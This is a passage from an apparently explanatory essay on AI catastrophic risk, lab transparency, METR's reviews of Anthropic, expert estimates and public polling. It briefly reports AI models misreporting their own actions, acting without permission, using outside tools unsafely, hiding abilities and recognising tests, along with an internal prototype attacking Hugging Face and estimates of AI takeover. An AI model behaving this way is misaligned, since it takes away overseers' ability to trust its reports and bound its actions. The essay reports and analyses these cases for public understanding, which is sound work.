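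New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a code of practice under which they give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

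A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the labs, that the compliance framework Anthropic publishes alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That may be so, but readers then learn only what Anthropic currently does, not what it is required to do.

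### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has read material from Anthropic that the public can't. METR (2026), a review published in May, examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

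METR reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

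Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

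Both findings matter to anyone who read only the public report. A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they get stronger, unless the safeguards also improve. The examples missing from the report would have made readers more worried.

In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress affects the public because it leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning, and its public report in August put the speed-up below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

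Although the public wording wasn't false, it hid how close the judgement was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quoted METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

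According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted, so readers know roughly what they have to take on trust.

By mid-October Anthropic had also begun giving METR wider access, under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's approval to publish. METR accepts no payment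 from the labs, although they give it free use of their models. But the labs choose their own reviewers, so a lab that disliked a review could choose someone else next time.

### News from the press and departing staff

In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model was less reliable at reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when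 that was unsafe.

OpenAI shelved a launch because of its own tests, which is what the public would want it to do. But outsiders can't tell from an interview how bad the results were. Labs normally publish a model report at launch, and California's law requires one only then, so there may never be a report on a model that fails its tests. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That leaves open what bar applies to models it uses only internally, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

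Test results also don't show what people inside the labs expect to happen. The public learned something about that in September, when Jacob Coxon issued a warning on leaving Anthropic and Evan Hubinger endorsed it. Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%, but he also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. His estimate is consistent with the "low" in Anthropic's report, because the report covers models that existed in the summer and his estimate covers models that nobody has built yet. People who read only the report could easily miss the larger worry about future models, and those who saw only the headlines might think that today's chatbots were an immediate threat to their lives.

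Departing staff don't all fear the same thing. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, then resigned and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and objects to more ordinary failures. Such statements are useful warnings but a poor substitute for records, because people who resign in protest are more worried than those who stay, and confidentiality may prevent them from showing their evidence.

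Under a voluntary framework, labs can let the US government examine their models before release, so the government could be a second source of information for the public. But in November The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, people can't tell what officials test for, or whether a model was released because it passed.

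### When secrecy protects people

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, because attackers could use that information before owners replaced vulnerable systems. They said that there was no immediate threat, that the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected, and that both companies would switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real.

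Anthropic had been much more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody and let other cryptographers check them. In December the labs had good reason to keep the methods secret, but people still learned that a problem existed and what to replace. A government with no stake in either company could also vouch for the claim.

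The case for Anthropic's redactions in November is weaker. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that explaining the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a faster race would increase the danger to everyone. But secrecy here serves both the company's commercial interest and the public's safety, so an outsider can't tell which was the reason for a particular redaction.

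Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that secrecy also harms safety. Cotra, who works at METR, says that labs learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because competitors find it hard to share details privately. Publication also lets outside scientists contribute, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than lab employees from faster AI development. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

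A lab can often disclose how large a danger is without revealing how to reproduce it. Anthropic could have published its central estimate of just under 2, and the chance that the true figure was higher, without explaining how its models had produced the speed-up.

### What nobody knows

Even complete disclosure would not tell the public the main thing, which is whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and Cotra calls the science of it "nascent". Labs publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

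Anthropic admits much of this. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises a research post in which the company wrote that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Results can change with the order of the possible answers, and a model that handles a first message well may behave badly by the fifth. Anthropic's August report lists several limitations, including that models may hide abilities, recognise tests more often than the company believes, and change suddenly as they get larger.

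People who see the same confidential evidence also disagree about it. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Experts had also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year. METR estimated about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

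The remedy for this kind of ignorance is slower and less certain than a disclosure law. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying labs' claims, which are mostly too vague to verify, and more effort producing new evidence. Governments could pay for some of that work, since labs have little incentive to.

### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Another group was asked only about cases in which people failed to control AI, and its median was 10%. Those cases are a subset of the ones covered by the first question and can't be more likely, so the higher median evidently came from the question's wording.

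In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated such risks for months. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate didn't bring the two groups to agreement. Both also underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

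Those surveys predate the models that attacked outside companies, and the newest estimates come from individuals. In a series of lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps as high as 50% without significant further precautions. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety at the US government's main AI agency. The figure depends on what governments and labs do next, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. People who give lectures about the danger are more worried than the average researcher, so his estimate can't show how expert opinion as a whole has changed since 2023.

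Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves and gain resources. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the experts disagreed less about whether the subject deserves work than their probability estimates suggest.

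Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that a forecaster's number deserves attention only if something supports it, such as an insurer's records of past car accidents or an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's path. Nobody has past AI extinctions to count or a tested theory for predicting one, so an expert's figure is a feeling expressed as a number. Forecasters who do well on elections haven't shown that they can judge rare disasters. The survey's inconsistent answers support this criticism. But the criticism applies equally to very low estimates, and not knowing the probability isn't evidence that AI is safe.

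### What a citizen can do with the numbers

Such estimates can help show whether a decision depends on which of them is right. The table takes four of them and spreads the risk evenly over the years each one covers, which is crude because the danger would probably be greater in some years than in others.

| Estimate | Total risk | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
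| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (includes loss of human power) | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% within ten years | above 1 in 100 |

Three of the four estimates are above HSE's yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 for risks to the public. The superforecasters' estimate is below that limit but still about fifty times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so a company would have to reduce the risk where it reasonably could. Citizens can therefore ask for precautions without deciding which estimate is right. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's view that the fears are overblown might choose a number below all four, but would also need to justify it.

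Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the figures even less. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Incident reports and secure test environments meet that standard, because they also protect companies like Hugging Face from ordinary break-ins. A long halt to training does not, because it would delay cures and cost a great deal. Whether to support one depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and voters would have to decide without a reliable estimate.

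## What does the public believe, and what risk would it accept?

Opinion polls can show how worried people are about AI and how much danger they would accept, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The answers depend heavily on the question. In polls taken between October 2025 and September 2026, the share of people who said AI might threaten humanity's survival ranged from 25% to 73%.

### How many people fear extinction?

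In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, for Politico, about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those three groups add up to the 63% in headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, when warnings from current and former Anthropic staff were in the news.

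Public First also asked the same question of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reported that across the six countries, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were more pessimistic than most.

Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a much lower figure. The company texted 3,543 Australians in early October 2025 and asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes and three-quarters said no.

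Someone who thinks the risk is moderate, or that the danger will come in 2060, could answer no in Roy Morgan's poll and still be counted in Politico's 63%. If Politico had counted only the two most worried answers, its American figure would have been 37%. Wording can't explain the whole gap, though, because Roy Morgan polled a different country a year before the Anthropic warnings.

The same pattern appears in American polls by YouGov, The Argument (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), Reuters (*AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023) and Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

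| Poll | Date | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | October 2025 | 3,543 Australians | Is there a risk of extinction within 20 years? | 25% yes |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
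| Reuters | May 2023 | US adults | Could AI threaten civilisation? | 61% yes |
| Politico | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

The lowest American figure comes from a question about whether extinction is likely, and the highest from a question about concern that it could happen. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could both call it unlikely and be very concerned about it, so the polls conflict less than they seem to. Roughly a quarter of Americans think extinction is likely, and a majority worry that it could happen.

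These polls make it hard to tell whether fear has grown. The figures of 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2026 come from different questions, so their similarity doesn't show that fear stayed the same. Roy Morgan did ask the same question twice, and the share saying yes rose from 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025.

Many people who fear AI mainly fear what other people will do with it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

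### Slow down, pause or stop?

Politico's poll also asked whether to go on developing AI. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could choose to pause development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, or to continue it for the sake of "significant benefits". In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. The pause was more popular than continuing in all six countries, but it won a majority only in Britain, at 51%.

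A year earlier, just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and it is hard to object to waiting for proof of safety if nobody mentions the downsides of waiting.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Evidently, some people choose a pause in a question with only two options because they have no milder choice.

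Support for slower and more tightly regulated development is more robust. In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. That question mentioned a drawback, but only a vague one. Opinion is more divided when the drawback is falling behind other countries. Majorities in several of the six countries Politico polled would let their own country fall behind for safety, but nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks.

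### The risk Australians would accept

Few polls ask people to choose between a stated risk and a stated benefit. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which researchers at the University of Queensland carried out in 2025, asked 933 Australians to do so. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported the main results:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
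- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

The last result is the nearest thing to a test of Häggström's guess that most people would turn down a 1% risk in return for a very long life. It gives him about half of what he expected. Consider a person with 40 years left who believes that the catastrophe would kill them. Accepting the offer gives an expected

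99% × (40 + 20) = 59.4 years,

so a person who refuses gives up more than 19 years of expected life. That isn't necessarily a mistake. They may care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan, or want no part in a gamble with other people's lives. They may also simply not believe that AI would deliver the benefits. To find out whether the size of the risk mattered to them, a survey could offer the same bargain to different people at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If just as many refused at 0.01%, they would be rejecting the gamble itself.

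If the other half would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, they are far more tolerant of risk than any regulator of nuclear plants or aircraft. Since 94% want AI to be as safe as flying, at least 44% must have given both answers, though the overlap would be smaller if some of the other half were undecided. Commercial flights kill about one passenger in 30 million, so the two standards differ by a factor of 300,000. Most likely, people use "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe", and accept more risk once a question mentions benefits.

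The large majority for a ten-year delay also depends on what people think they would lose by waiting. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in those ten years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves an expected

4.5% × 8 billion = 360 million lives.

By this count, the delay is worthwhile unless AI would have prevented more than about 58% of the deaths during it. Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent that many. Someone who expects AI to bring only better software and a few new drugs has no reason to hurry. A 50-year delay is a bigger sacrifice, because many adults would die before it ended.

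The survey also found that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When asked to choose, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect by experts' estimates, or 30,000 times by AI specialists' estimates. The article gives a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight and a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. The figures are in different units, and dividing 2% by the risk per flight gives 600,000, not 4,000.

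The article doesn't show its calculation, but it compares the danger to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. Five full Dreamliners carry roughly 1,600 people, so daily crashes would kill about 600,000 people a year. That is 4,000 times the roughly 150 people who die in commercial aviation each year. The article therefore seems to compare annual deaths with annual deaths, which is legitimate.

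The 600,000 probably comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Its superforecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity, and that includes a 0.38% chance of extinction. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10%, or 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is

0.38% × 8 billion + 1.62% × 800 million = 43 million.

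Over 75 years that is about 580,000 a year, or 3,900 times the number who die in aviation. The AI specialists' figures were 12% and 3%, and the same method gives

3% × 8 billion + 9% × 800 million = 312 million,

or about 28,000 times as many deaths as aviation. Both results are close to Noetel's.

The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the picture of daily crashes is misleading. Plane crashes would kill a steady number of people every day, whereas the superforecasters' estimate implies a 98% chance of no AI catastrophe this century. Noetel also calls this the risk that Australians "currently face", but the forecasts cover every AI system built before 2100, so an average over 75 years is a poor measure of the risk from the models in use now.

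Aviation is also an exceptionally strict standard. Spread over everyone alive, 580,000 deaths a year is a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000 per person, roughly the same as taking six flights a day for a year. That is within HSE's yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, so AI could be thousands of times deadlier than flying and still meet that limit.

### What do people know about AI?

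Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 95% of adults said they had heard at least a little about AI, and 57% rated its risks to society as high. People can have heard of AI without knowing much about it. In a quiz Pew gave Americans in December 2022, only 30% recognised the use of AI in all six everyday examples. But recognising AI in a shopping site has little to do with judging whether a stronger model might escape control, and someone who does badly on the quiz can still understand that AI might kill them.

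It matters more whether people know what AI can do and who is supposed to oversee it. In a poll in the early summer of 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% about the same and 17% better. By then AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer "worse" is defensible, since "reasoning" could include the common sense that chatbots sometimes lack, but it suggests that many people judge AI by the mistakes they have seen rather than by what the strongest models can do. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's new AI Safety Institute.

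Many people haven't made up their minds about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. A poll that offers only a pause or continued development will push some of these people into an opinion they didn't have.

Small probabilities are hard to judge, even for people who follow the subject. In a 2001 study, *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how safe a chemical plant was. Participants gave much the same answer whether they had read that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. They distinguished between such figures only when the researchers described familiar risks, such as car accidents, for comparison. SARA's reference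 to aviation provides such a comparison. Answers to a question that only asks whether 1% or 0.1% is acceptable deserve less weight, because respondents have no familiar risk to compare those figures with.

People also tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, even if they know about this tendency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) suggests that this makes warnings about fast AI progress feel unrealistic. It adds that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have lived through.

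### How information changes opinions

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections that colleagues had suggested, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

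People estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the other 54 didn't change it.

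Those who knew least moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards people who had known less tended to give higher estimates than people who had known more. The newcomers therefore don't seem to have been simply catching up with what better-informed people already knew. Their confidence also rose more than anyone else's, after about an hour. They may have learned something important, or a practised speaker's delivery may have persuaded them. The groups are small, and the experts' apparent decline comes from two people.

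The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing the talk. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, which had no comparison group that heard a different talk, such as one by a sceptic. The event shows that newcomers' opinions can change quickly, but not whether those opinions became more accurate.

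Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a larger and better-controlled test for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms are therefore probably wrong, at least about the effect of headlines. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

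Making people worry is easier than making them do something about it. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Internet searches for "AI regulation" showed a similar pattern. They stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after reports of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and were looking for the most effective message, so their results are better evidence of what moves people than of what people believe.

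### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

In The Argument's poll, 27% of American voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two political issues. That is odd if so many voters believe extinction is likely. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 of the 27 percentage points who did. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely to name AI than voters in general, at about 7% compared with 6%.

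One explanation is that many of these people don't really believe AI will destroy humanity. They may say it will because they dislike AI or the people who sell it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interprets Politico's 63% partly this way, as a sign of deep hostility rather than a guide to the actual danger. Concern also tends to look greater when people rate each threat separately than when they name problems themselves. In a July 2025 survey for the Australian National University, 77% rated the use of AI to attack Australians as a major or moderate threat, the highest share for any of 15 threats, according to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025). But when Trippenbach and colleagues asked people in five countries to name important problems unprompted, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and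 unemployment.

The other explanation is that people are sincere but feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried about losing his job and about machines turning on people, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is largely right, because one vote is unlikely to change what a lab trains. Voters also have no obvious party to choose, since few Americans think either party handles AI better. Even Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so it would be unreasonable to call people insincere because they haven't changed their lives.

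People do act when they have a practical way to affect the outcome, and residents can sometimes stop a data centre by objecting at a planning meeting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 31% of them strongly, and data centres became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. But much of that opposition is about electricity bills and the local environment, so it is better evidence that people will act on a grievance against AI companies than that they will act on a fear of extinction.

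Helplessness explains why people don't march or change jobs, but it doesn't fully explain the answers to The Argument's poll, because naming AI as a top issue takes no effort. Some of the 27% probably don't firmly believe that humanity will die out. Others may name only issues on which politicians offer them a choice. The poll also came before the warnings of September 2026, and opinions that seem weakly held can grow stronger. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion: polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it.

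The doubts about sincerity are a serious problem for setting a numerical limit on risk. A government shouldn't treat "almost certain" as a probability, or assume that everyone who rejected a 1% risk in a survey had thought about that number. These doubts matter less for independent safety standards, which large numbers of people support whether they think extinction is likely or merely possible. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". If a party campaigned on a specific limit to AI development and explained what people would have to give up, its share of the vote would be better evidence of what people want than another survey question about extinction.

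## How could the public decide together?

Most of the leading labs are American, so the US Congress could turn public opinion into an order the labs would have to obey. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do this.

### A ban in law

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, which should include internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

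Voters would have no direct say. Congress would pass the ban, and the agency, advised by a board of experts, would then decide which advanced models were safe enough to deploy. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so the agency would presumably have to choose one.

The definition of superintelligence is a weak point because it includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), makes this objection in its title. People who want to ban AI that could overthrow a government may not want to lose the chatbots they use now. The article also reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

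Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will then decide which bills get a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto this one. The bill could therefore fail even if most voters wanted it.

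### What voters decided in the midterms

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 elections thought AI would do society more harm than good. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of exit-poll respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Only 6% had named AI as a top issue in The Argument's poll that spring and summer. The warnings from Anthropic staff came between the two polls, but the figures don't show how much opinion changed, because the exit poll asked about AI directly and combined it with data centres.

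Voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction in a victory speech. But much of the campaign was about data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning mainly against them. A vote for Brown is therefore poor evidence of how much risk the voter would accept from a stronger model.

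Two groups with money from the AI industry fought over regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and has funding from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election contests.

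They clashed most visibly in a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that groups from the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But the crypto group Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so this is weaker evidence about AI money than the headline suggests. Money may matter more after an election, because access to lawmakers helps a group block or weaken a bill, which is easier than passing one. But spending on a candidate doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on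 advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Voters got a direct say over data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. The measures bind developers, but only locally, and state law often protects projects already approved. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. A town can protect its own neighbourhood by rejecting a data centre, but the lab can train the same model elsewhere.

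### Officials who decide in private

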